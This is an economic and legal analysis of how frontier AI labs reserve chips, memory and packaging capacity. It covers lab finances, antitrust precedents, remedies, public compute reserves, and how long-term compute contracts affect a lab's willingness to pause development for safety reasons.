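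Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Compute doesn't explain the whole swing, because the third quarter also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Growth was also slowing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adjusted operating margin is a better guide to what the short-term compute cost, because Anthropic attributes the margin's fall from 19% to 15% primarily to that compute.

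Even so, Anthropic agreed to buy more capacity from SpaceX. By October their agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side can now give notice on the first agreement before January 2027 or on the second before March.

A lab without a boom in sales could hardly have paid for this. The original fee comes to $15 billion a year, more than three times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The surge in demand that caused the shortage also brought in the money to relieve it. A lab that ran short because others had reserved the supply, rather than because of demand for its own products, would have had to persuade investors to pay.

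Investors have been willing to fund future capacity if a supplier shares the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips that Anthropic planned when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection, ranks behind the rest for repayment and pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion funds five data-centre projects where Google supports the rent.

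Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs, but that may be too optimistic for later months. Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments can be terminated or depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise money. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies whose revenue comes only from AI data centres, though he competes with those companies for tenants and so is not a neutral source. Anthropic's financing is also weak evidence about a lab that Broadcom and Google have no reason to support.

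### OpenAI bought more and changed its mind

OpenAI took the opposite approach. In the autumn of 2025 it announced deals with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD for at least 26 gigawatts, though it was using only 1.9 gigawatts at the end of that year. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The figures cover different periods, so the reduction is smaller than it looks, but OpenAI also dropped the expansion of its Texas campus in March 2026.

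Heavy buying did help OpenAI in the spring, when it could offer higher limits to customers Anthropic was turning away. Its lead in compute doesn't seem to have lasted. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that both labs would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, and by the third quarter Anthropic was spending at an annual rate close to $40 billion. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

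OpenAI's large bookings therefore did not stop Anthropic, a smaller rival, from almost catching up within a year, though they may have made catching up more expensive. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, warned in the spring that OpenAI was locking up premium supply and that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute. He was partly right, since Anthropic ended up in a data centre that its owner had struggled to use.

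### Compute by lab, and whether models follow it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public estimates of how much compute each frontier lab uses for research, training and serving its models. The last column below shows each estimate as a fraction of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of running compute |
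|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the large ones, because the company disclosed its electrical power and Epoch AI converted that into chips. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, guessed that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a lower figure, though Anthropic also uses cheaper chips. For Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the frontier lab's chips from those used by the rest of the company.

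In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also had the most compute a year earlier, by the median estimates. So the foreclosure prediction about model quality is roughly right about which labs are in the leading group, but it fails within that group. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, and in May Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both of them at coding agents, although it probably had more compute than Anthropic.

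The correlation between compute and model quality also doesn't show which causes which. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and it could spend that much because customers wanted its models. Good models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps train the next models. A lab can start this cycle with either good models or a lot of compute.

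Owning chips isn't enough to reach the frontier. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but its advertising and content feeds used perhaps half of them. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but DeepMind probably used less than half of that. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five and still rented some out to customers including Google and Anthropic.

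### Labs founded since 2023

Of the five companies in the table, only SpaceXAI was founded in 2023 or later, as xAI. It trained on Nvidia GPUs, mostly in its own data centres. Competition for capacity was already fierce, and in 2024 OpenAI took some that had been meant for Musk, according to Axios. Even so, xAI's two Memphis sites had about 550,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. So a newcomer could still reach the frontier, though few have as much money as Musk.

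Two Chinese labs founded in 2023 came close to the frontier with far less computing power. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had altered to comply with US export rules. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s. The gap is very large, although the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because DeepSeek's covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

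The other Chinese lab, Moonshot, makes the Kimi models and lets anyone download their weights, the numbers that define a trained model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI found a larger gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, an older Chinese lab. The two estimates don't conflict because they measure different skills.

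Younger American labs have not joined the leading group. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025, have each raised billions of dollars. Nvidia invested in both, and Google agreed to sell Safe Superintelligence access to its TPUs, so chip suppliers evidently want new labs as customers. Neither lab is among the five whose compute Epoch AI tracks. A lack of chips is only one possible reason, since both labs are still young.

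Amodei said in his interview with Patel that he expects three or perhaps four strong companies, as in cloud computing, because entry takes vast capital and rare skills, and because each new entrant lowers the profits that attracted it. Such a market would have few companies even if nobody reserved capacity.

xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had all established themselves before Nvidia's supply commitments jumped in the year to October 2026, so their record is limited evidence about newer labs. A lab founded in 2026 faces a much more heavily booked market, and it is too early to know how such labs will fare.

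### Other reasons why labs keep up or fall behind

Power and buildings explain part of the pattern. By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The 4 to 8 million not running are at least comparable to the 4.5 million that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were using together. Anthropic's partners spread its new data centres over five projects with several developers, partly because sites with large grid connections are scarce. Colossus 1's great advantage was that it already had electricity.

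Talent seems to matter as well. In 2025 Meta had chips but not the models it wanted, and Mark Zuckerberg began recruiting leading researchers with very large pay packages. He also promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", so compute is part of what attracts talent. The effects of talent and compute would be hard to separate even with complete data.

Efficiency gains let a lab do more with the chips it has. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, which implies about 1.8 times as much work from each unit of compute. These gains help a lab that is short of compute serve its customers, but they don't close the gap with a rival that has more hardware, because the rival benefits from better chips and software too.

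Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mainly helps labs that are behind. They can copy skills that took another lab a great deal of compute to discover. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If distillation explains much of their progress, a lab without reserved capacity can stay a few months behind the frontier but will struggle to lead.

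These labs differ even more in money than in chips. A Voronoi chart compares the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025 with $0.18 billion at Z.ai and $0.14 billion at MiniMax. The figures for the two Chinese labs cover only part of a year, but a full year would still leave a gap of more than ten to one.

US export controls are the closest thing to an experiment in excluding labs from chips. They bar Chinese labs from Nvidia's best accelerators, which is harsher than lacking a reservation, since a lab without one can still rent. On the estimates above, the best Chinese open-weight models are only three to seven months behind. If a legal ban causes a delay of that size, being late in Nvidia's queue should delay a well-funded American lab by less.

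The comparison is imperfect because Chinese labs could use chips they had bought before the rules tightened or rented abroad, and distillation may hide some of the rules' effect. Test scores also don't measure how many customers a lab can serve. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. Weaker demand and lower prices must account for some of that gap, but a shortage of chips for serving customers would also reduce revenue, leaving the labs with less money to reserve future capacity.

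### Exclusion, delay or higher cost?

Higher cost is the best-supported effect of reserving capacity. The evidence includes the premium in Anthropic's accounts and a rise of about 30% in hourly GPU rental prices in early 2026. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause of the rise was heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. That demand would have raised prices even without reservations, so only some unknown part of the increase is due to reservations.

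In one well-documented case, Anthropic faced a two-month delay in the spring of 2026, partly through its own fault. The delay became public because Anthropic had millions of users to complain. A lab that waited half a year for a training cluster would probably keep quiet to avoid worrying investors.

Nobody has produced a clear example of a lab that had the money and the researchers but failed to reach the frontier because others had reserved the chips. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because founders who gave up after a cloud company quoted them a two-year wait would not appear in any dataset. Epoch AI's estimates by lab also stop in December 2025, before the worst of the shortage and most of Nvidia's new commitments. To look for exclusion properly, a researcher would need records of the requests that chip designers and cloud companies turned down or postponed, with the dates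 and prices offered, but those companies treat such records as confidential.

New labs have had some protection because most AI compute goes to users other than the five labs in the table. Those five used about 38% of the compute running at the end of 2025, or about half if chips take six months to install. A newcomer could outbid companies that use accelerators for less valuable work, much as accelerator designers could once outbid phone makers for wafers. But ownership of compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

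That protection could shrink quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive, and the two labs may not be able to pay for that much compute. But if their share came anywhere near 80%, a new lab would have to take its chips from the companies it hoped to compete with.

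## Can competition law or public allocation stop a lock-up?

A company that can't get chips because others have booked the capacity could sue, complain to a competition authority or ask its government to change who is supplied first. A US lawsuit would probably fail, because judges there see heavy buying of a scarce input as ordinary competition. European rules are stricter on large firms, but cases can take many years. Governments can move faster, though mostly by delaying other buyers' orders.

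### Exclusive contracts in American law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolisation. A plaintiff has to show that a firm has monopoly power in some market, and that it gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. Nvidia might meet the first requirement, since it charges about three and a half times what its goods cost to make, although its market share would be smaller if a judge counted Google's and Amazon's own chips. No lab comes close to meeting it, since Akimitsu's concentration score for the use of frontier models is about the same as for a market split evenly among nearly nine firms.

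The usual test for exclusive contracts comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961). A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The supplier backed out just before the first delivery and argued that the contract broke antitrust law. Two lower courts agreed, because the station would soon burn more coal than the rest of the Florida peninsula.

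The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. It said judges must identify the product, then the area in which buyers can realistically find suppliers, and then decide whether the contract closes off a substantial share of that market. About 700 producers could have supplied the power station, which would have needed at most about 1% of their coal. The Court also said that a contract's dollar value ordinarily matters little, so the size of Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments would not be enough on its own to show a violation.

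There are far fewer chip suppliers than coal mines, so a plaintiff would find it easier to show that a large share of supply was locked up. In the 2001 Microsoft case, a federal appeals court said plaintiffs usually need to show a share of roughly 40–50%. Nvidia probably uses between half and two-thirds of TSMC's advanced packaging.

An exclusivity clause can shut rivals out of more supply than a large purchase does alone. Suppose a memory maker with 30% of the market sells two-thirds of its output to Nvidia. AMD can still bid for the remaining third, or 10% of the market, unless the contract also forbids the memory maker to supply AMD. Nobody has published such a clause in a contract for leading-edge wafers, packaging or HBM.

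The plaintiff would also have to rely on the Sherman Act. The judges applied the Clayton Act to the coal contract, but that act covers conditions that a seller imposes on a buyer, and here a buyer would be restricting a seller. The Sherman Act is no easier to use, since the Court held that a contract that passes the Clayton Act test also complies with the Sherman Act.

A case against a lab would be weaker still. OpenAI's letters with Samsung and SK Hynix don't oblige anyone to deliver memory. Even if they were firm contracts for 40% of the world's DRAM, the main losers would be phone and computer makers, which don't compete with OpenAI. Rival labs mostly get their memory inside accelerators, under contracts signed by chip designers and cloud companies. A large new customer doesn't break antitrust law just by pushing up the price of memory.

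### Paying too much for an input

The closest American precedent for raising rivals' costs is the Supreme Court's *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc.* (2007). Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, bought about 65% of the alder logs sold in the Pacific Northwest. Ross-Simmons, a smaller sawmill, closed in 2001 after log prices rose and lumber prices fell. The trial judge told jurors that they could find against Weyerhaeuser if it had bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to keep them from Ross-Simmons. The jury awarded $26 million, which the trial court tripled to about $79 million.

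The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict. The Department of Justice had supported Weyerhaeuser in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*. A plaintiff now has to prove that the buyer's bidding raised the cost of its own output above the revenue from selling it, and that the buyer has a dangerous probability of recovering that loss later by using its power over suppliers. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decides Predatory Bidding Case*, plaintiffs would find such claims very difficult to win.

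Nvidia would easily defeat such a claim. At a gross margin of 72%, its goods cost 28 cents for each dollar of sales, so at current prices its costs would have to rise to about three and a half times their present level before it sold at a loss. It is less clear whether Nvidia could recover such a loss. The justices noted that a buyer that faces the same rivals in the markets where it buys and sells might recover its losses by charging its own customers more, and Nvidia faces AMD and Broadcom in both.

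The test also misses the most plausible way for a chip designer to hurt its rivals. In the earlier example of raising rivals' costs, the dominant firm's profit rises from 18 to 20 when it buys two components it can't use. It never sells below cost, so it would probably win under this test.

Independent labs are more likely to lose money, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. But a plaintiff would have to trace the loss to the lab's bidding rather than to research or accounting charges. The plaintiff would also have to explain how the lab would recover the money while still competing with Google and Meta, which have advertising profits to spend.

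Emails about starving a rival would help a plaintiff less than one might expect, because in Weyerhaeuser the Supreme Court replaced a jury instruction based on the buyer's purpose with a test based on costs. The justices also listed innocent reasons for buying heavily, including guarding against future shortages, which is the ordinary reason for reserving capacity. Evidence of intent would be more useful for explaining an ambiguous contract clause, or for showing that a company booked far more than its managers honestly expected to need. The hoarding charge against Alcoa failed on that last question.

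### Dominant firms in the European Union

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The European Commission explains how it applies the article in its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted in September. EU judges don't have to follow the guidelines.

Under Article 102, a buyer can be dominant as well as a seller. Officials treat a share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance. They consider dominance generally unlikely below 40% unless competitors face serious capacity limits, as in accelerators. Nvidia would have more than 50% if officials defined the market as TSMC's packaging. OpenAI has about 11% of the world's running compute, far below 40%, so a lab that booked memory would very likely fall outside Article 102.

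The European Commission presumes harm when a dominant company gets a supplier to promise it all or most of the supplier's output. A large order alone isn't enough. Officials will generally treat an order as exclusive in practice only if they have evidence that the company intended to require or encourage exclusivity. A memo about keeping memory chips from AMD could therefore decide a European case, though it would do little to help an American plaintiff who complained of overbidding.

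Nvidia could argue that the contracts were short, or covered too little of the market to exclude anyone. In its 2019 exclusivity case against Broadcom, the Commission considered one to three years a long time, given the industry and the contracts' automatic renewals. Nvidia's commitments mostly run for two or three years.

If the bookings aren't exclusive, officials have to show that the company departed from normal competition and that its conduct could exclude rivals. Limiting a competitor's growth can be enough. Officials don't have to prove direct harm to consumers or, generally, that the company sold at a loss. Nvidia could then argue that the benefits of its bookings, such as the packaging lines SPIL is building for it, outweigh the harm, but it would have to prove this.

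The guidelines are strictest on conduct whose only economic purpose is to restrict competition. A dominant chip designer that booked packaging capacity and left it unused to keep it from rivals would have almost no defence. Nvidia uses the capacity it books to make chips that it sells, so this rule would matter mainly if demand slumped.

Abbott argues in *Competing Too Well* (2026) that the guidelines leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. This is a fair worry for Nvidia, which has to plan its orders without knowing how narrowly officials will define the market. But the Commission softened its 2024 draft after heavy criticism, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026).

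The guidelines also cover a dominant supplier that refuses to serve a lab. If the supplier developed a product only for itself, it has to share it only when the other firm can't compete without it and would lose all effective ability to compete. The test is easier to meet for a product developed for outsiders, such as Nvidia's GPUs. This gives any dominant firm a reason to keep its chips to itself, because opening them to competitors makes it harder to close them off again.

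Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands. No judge can create a second TSMC, so the argument holds there, but it is less convincing for reservations. Nvidia, the largest holder, is an American company that sells in Europe, so an American or European authority could order it to give up a booking without having any power over Taiwan.

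Delay is a bigger obstacle. The Commission fined Intel in 2009 for conduct that had ended in 2007, and EU judges were still ruling on the case in December 2025. A chip designer short of memory in 2027 can't wait that long. The Commission moved faster against Broadcom, ordering it to suspend the disputed clauses about four months after opening its investigation, while the case continued. Officials could do the same to a clause that barred a memory maker from supplying AMD.

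### What authorities have investigated

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares in the labs or a claim on their revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or a degree of exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. Staff warned that these deals could affect other developers' access to compute and make it harder for the labs to switch suppliers. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

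Several authorities have examined Nvidia:

- **United States:** In 2024 the press reported that the Justice Department was looking at whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought other companies' chips.
- **European Union:** Commission officials reportedly asked Nvidia's customers and rivals in late 2024 whether it sold GPUs in bundles with other products.
- **France:** Competition officials searched Nvidia's local offices in 2023, according to press reports. In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French authority listed supply restrictions among the possible abuses by chip providers.
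- **China:** The market regulator announced in September 2025 a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law and the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Those conditions included supplying Chinese customers on fair terms.

By the end of 2025, neither officials nor the press had described reserving wafers, packaging or memory as the suspected offence in any of these inquiries. The French and Chinese concerns about supply come closest, but they are about how Nvidia shares out its finished products. Authorities often investigate in private for a long time, so there could be a case about reservations that isn't public.

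Memory makers have faced antitrust cases over collusion rather than capacity reservations. In 2005 Samsung agreed to pay a $300 million fine in the United States for fixing DRAM prices with its competitors. Prosecutors would find it far easier to attack a secret agreement among the three HBM makers to hold back output than a long-term contract between one of them and Nvidia.

### Remedies and their side effects

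A judge can impose a remedy only after finding a violation, but lawmakers could write general rules for scarce capacity.

| Remedy | Intended effect | How a holder might get round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-it-or-lose-it rule | Unused bookings return to the supplier in time for others | Run low-value work or pile up chips | Buyers lose their cushion against surprise demand |
| Resale rights | Holders can pass on bookings without the supplier's consent | Ask a price that no rival will pay | Suppliers lose control over who uses their lines |
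| Limits on contract length | Capacity comes up for sale more often | Keep renewing short contracts | Suppliers have less reason to build |
| Disclosure | Rivals and officials can see what is left, and when | Report only broad totals | Suppliers may use the details to coordinate prices |
| Shared capacity | Newcomers get a set portion of new lines | Back a newcomer that resells to the holder | Some capacity goes to less productive users |

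A use-it-or-lose-it rule for chips needs an early deadline. The utilities on the New England pipeline cancelled their bookings too late for anyone else to ship gas. Likewise, a wafer slot that opens up a week before production starts is useless to a company without a finished design and the memory to go with it.

Resale rights would do little during a shortage. If a wafer earns Nvidia 100 and would earn AMD 70, no price suits both. The two could trade if demand for Nvidia's chips fell and the same wafer earned Nvidia only 40. Even then, Nvidia might refuse to sell in order to keep AMD out, so the rule would need to set a deadline or a maximum price.

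Limits on contract length could make the shortage worse. A two-year contract signed when construction of a leading-edge fab starts would expire around the time the fab opened, so it would not reassure the supplier. A better rule would limit how much existing capacity one buyer can hold and exempt new lines that the buyer helps to finance.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Nvidia already publishes its total commitments and when they fall due, but not how much is for memory, wafers or packaging. More detail would let rivals plan and might have calmed the reaction to OpenAI's 900,000 wafers. Companies could report the sensitive parts to a regulator in confidence, which would keep the three memory makers from studying each other's contracts.

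Setting aside capacity for newcomers could help them more directly than the other remedies. If TSMC packages between 2.0 and 2.3 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, a 5% set-aside would provide 100,000 to 115,000 wafers, more than the 81,000 that Epoch AI estimates Google's chips used in 2025. The fall in fares after the airport law of 2000 suggests that requiring room for newcomers can work. But packaging capacity is harder to share than airport gates because a newcomer also needs logic wafers and HBM. Officials would have to set aside all three in matching amounts, or the packaging would go unused.

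### When governments choose who goes first

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the US government to place orders that suppliers must fill before others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) mentions it as one way for a government to acquire chips. The Act also exempts suppliers from damages if they break other contracts to fill a priority order, so even a firm reservation gives its holder little protection against the government.

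A priority order doesn't add capacity, so any wafers the government takes are wafers other customers don't get. The US Defense Production Act covers Nvidia, Micron's American plants and TSMC's fabs in Arizona, but not TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows the Commission to impose priority orders in a supply crisis, but mainly on plants that accepted this possibility in return for special status or public support.

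Some American lawmakers want domestic buyers to come first. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip designers to offer advanced accelerators to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Congress left it out of the final law. The measure would free very few chips today, since Nvidia now sells hardly any accelerators to China. A rule that also covered exports to allies would free far more, but would leave labs and cloud companies in those countries with fewer.

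Other governments negotiate directly with Nvidia. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea's government and leading companies would deploy more than 260,000 of its GPUs, enough for roughly three-quarters of a gigawatt of data center capacity. Two of the three companies that make Nvidia's HBM are South Korean, an advantage few countries have. The United Arab Emirates reportedly reached a preliminary agreement with the United States in 2025 to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Such deals help the buying countries' labs, but in a shortage they lengthen the wait for everyone else.

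Poorer countries can't compete for chips in this way, and many lack the power supply and data centres to run them. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that reserving part of existing cloud capacity for them at subsidised prices would help sooner than setting aside chips for delivery. Subsidised cloud capacity would also suit small labs and universities, which usually need compute for a limited time and have nowhere to put the machines.

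### A public compute reserve

Sastry and colleagues also describe a more ambitious option, without recommending it. One government, or several together, would buy most or all of the leading-edge accelerators at market prices, then resell them or rent out time on them. Paying the market price would preserve the incentive to build fabs. The main purpose would be to control the pace of AI progress, but the buyers would also decide who got compute.

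In one illustration, officials review the risks every six months. If they decide AI is advancing too quickly, they limit each customer to half its order, and the reserve buys the rest and keeps it for at least another six months. Meanwhile, the reserve could recover some of its cost by renting out the chips for less risky work.

If Nvidia's revenue reaches about $720 billion in fiscal 2028, as its growth forecast implies, the reserve would have to spend around $180 billion to buy half of Nvidia's output for six months. The chips would lose value while the reserve held them, and its purchases could raise prices for other buyers.

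Sastry and colleagues compare this with a simpler quota on the number of AI chips that companies may make each year. A quota would need no public money for chips, but it would raise prices and discourage investment in new fabs. It also wouldn't let officials choose who got the chips, so the richest labs would probably outbid the rest.

A reserve could protect a small lab from being outbid, but it wouldn't necessarily help a small chip designer. If officials bought finished accelerators, Nvidia would still hold its bookings at TSMC and the memory makers, and AMD would find it no easier to get more HBM. To help chip designers, the reserve would have to buy wafers, packaging and memory and divide them among those companies. Officials would then be choosing between chip designs as well as labs.

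Sastry and colleagues point out that a reserve might give its member states, or the officials who run it, excessive power. They compare it to a central bank, which controls the supply of money at some distance from party politics. But a central bank doesn't usually decide which companies may borrow, while the reserve could refuse to supply a particular lab. Frontier labs would lobby it hard, with more money than a newcomer has. A lab that Nvidia turns down today can try AMD, Google or a cloud company, but if the reserve held nearly all the chips, a lab it rejected would have almost no other supplier.

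## Do capacity commitments make it harder for a lab to slow down?

A public reserve could slow AI development by keeping chips away from labs, and a lab can slow itself down by pausing the training of its most capable models when it finds a safety problem. If the lab has committed years ahead to pay for compute, it owes the money whether or not it trains anything, so its contracts affect the cost of pausing.

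### The bill for a three-month pause

Suppose a lab spends $2 billion a month on compute, half for research and half to serve customers, and pauses its research for three months. If it pays only for the compute it uses, the pause saves $3 billion. Under a take-or-pay commitment it saves nothing, because it owes the money whether or not it uses the chips.

The lab can reduce the loss by using the research chips to serve customers. This will probably earn less than the lab pays for the compute, because it has to find extra customers quickly and may have to cut its prices. If it earns 60 cents for each dollar of compute, it still loses $1.2 billion of the $3 billion.

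That recovery rate varies a lot between labs. Anthropic was short of compute for paying customers in the spring of 2026, so it might have recovered all it spent on research chips, or more. It would then have wanted to keep the chips under either kind of contract. xAI had more chips than its users needed and would have recovered much less.

Recovery probably also falls as a pause goes on, because customers leave for rivals with newer models. The table compares a steady 60% recovery rate with one that starts at 60% and drops by 20 percentage points every three months.

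| Length of pause | Paid for research compute | Loss at a steady 60% | Loss with falling recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 6 months | $6 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 9 months | $9 billion | $3.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 12 months | $12 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

An exit clause doesn't help much with a short pause. Anthropic's original lease of Colossus 1 let either side leave on 90 days' notice. Under those terms, a lab that gave notice on the first day of a three-month pause would still pay for almost the whole pause and then lose the chips.

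### Aren't the payments a sunk cost?

A lab that has committed to the $3 billion owes it whether it pauses or continues, so the payment shouldn't affect a rational lab's decision. The contract still matters, because a lab that pays only for what it uses could avoid the $3 billion by pausing.

Let N be what three months of research is worth to the lab, before it pays for compute but after it subtracts the harm it expects from the safety problem. Then:

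pay-as-used: the lab continues if N > $3 billion

take-or-pay: the lab continues if N > $1.8 billion

The second threshold is the customer income the lab gives up by keeping the chips on research. Suppose the research is worth $4 billion and the expected harm is $1.5 billion, so N is $2.5 billion. The lab pauses if it pays only for what it uses but continues under take-or-pay, although the danger is the same. It continues because it ignores sunk costs, as economists recommend.

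The contract changes the decision only when N lies between the two thresholds. A lab that thinks a three-month lead is worth $20 billion will probably continue under either contract, and a lab that expects a disaster will pause under either. Commitments therefore matter most when safety concerns are moderate and the lab could reasonably decide either way.

Owning chips has much the same effect. Google has already paid for its TPUs, and running them costs little beyond the electricity, so it would save very little by pausing. But a lab renting under a take-or-pay contract still has to make payments every month.

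### Lenders and investors

The lab in the example pays $6 billion during its pause, while the model meant to bring in more revenue is late. Amodei's warning that an overcommitted lab could go bankrupt applies here because a pause can leave a lab as short of revenue as a bad forecast can. A lab with plenty of cash can absorb a $1.2 billion loss, but one close to the limit of what it can afford may see the same pause as a threat to its survival.

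Debt makes slowing down even harder. If Anthropic repaid the $34.5 billion behind its five-year TPU lease evenly, it would owe about $575 million a month before interest, or $1.7 billion over a three-month pause. The payments will start lower because, according to Epoch AI, the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Broadcom's guarantee doesn't protect Anthropic. After a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold, so Anthropic could lose the machines.

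Labs also depend on investors who expect fast growth. In July 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect a compute bill of $856 billion, up from about $600 billion in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It also projected that it would burn $278 billion of cash. A company that needs so much outside money could lose more from a pause that alarms investors than from the compute left unused during the pause.

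OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in August, when OpenAI announced its first pause. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend partly on "market pressures" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But he also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and replacing them would be expensive too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, while another found the company's warnings credible.

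According to the same article, Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February 2026. Excessive compute commitments probably don't explain the change, since Amodei was explaining that same month why Anthropic had bought less compute than some competitors.

### Who uses the compute instead?

A pausing lab may get more money by subletting its chips than by serving customers. At 80% of the contract price, the lab in the example would recover $2.4 billion and lose $0.6 billion. In a shortage, though, the highest offer may well come from another frontier lab, perhaps a less cautious one, a problem called leakage. If 70% of the sublet compute goes into training frontier models elsewhere, the pause reduces total frontier training compute by only 30% of what the lab gave up.

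SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows how quickly a competitor can take over a whole data centre, although SpaceX wasn't pausing for safety reasons.

A pay-as-you-go contract doesn't solve the problem, because the cloud company will rent the returned chips to the next customer in the queue, and the lab has no say in who that is. Take-or-pay makes a pause expensive, but it also lets the lab keep the chips from a rival. The lab can use them for its own customers, which in this example costs $0.6 billion more than subletting them, use them for safety research, or leave them idle.

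However, no contract stops customers from leaving. If the lab's next model is late, some customers will switch to a rival, which can spend the extra revenue on more compute.

### Keeping a place in the queue

In a shortage, a lab that gives up its chips may not be able to get them back when it wants to resume. Suppose the lab that pays for what it uses has to wait three extra months, so its three-month pause lasts six. The safety problem is fixed by then, so those extra months of research would have been worth the full $4 billion. The lab saves $3 billion in fees while it waits, so the extra delay costs it $1 billion, almost as much as the $1.2 billion that the lab with a take-or-pay contract loses. If the wait were longer or the research more valuable, the lab with the reservation would lose less by pausing.

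Spare capacity helps even more. A lab that normally uses 80% of its reserved research compute could make up three months of lost work by running at 100% for the next year. It could also tighten its safeguards without taking chips from research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of AI models takes about 20% of the inference compute (compute for running models) it covers. But a lab has to pay for spare capacity all the time, and in a race it will be tempted to use it. Because chips were scarce in 2026, few frontier labs are likely to have had much to spare.

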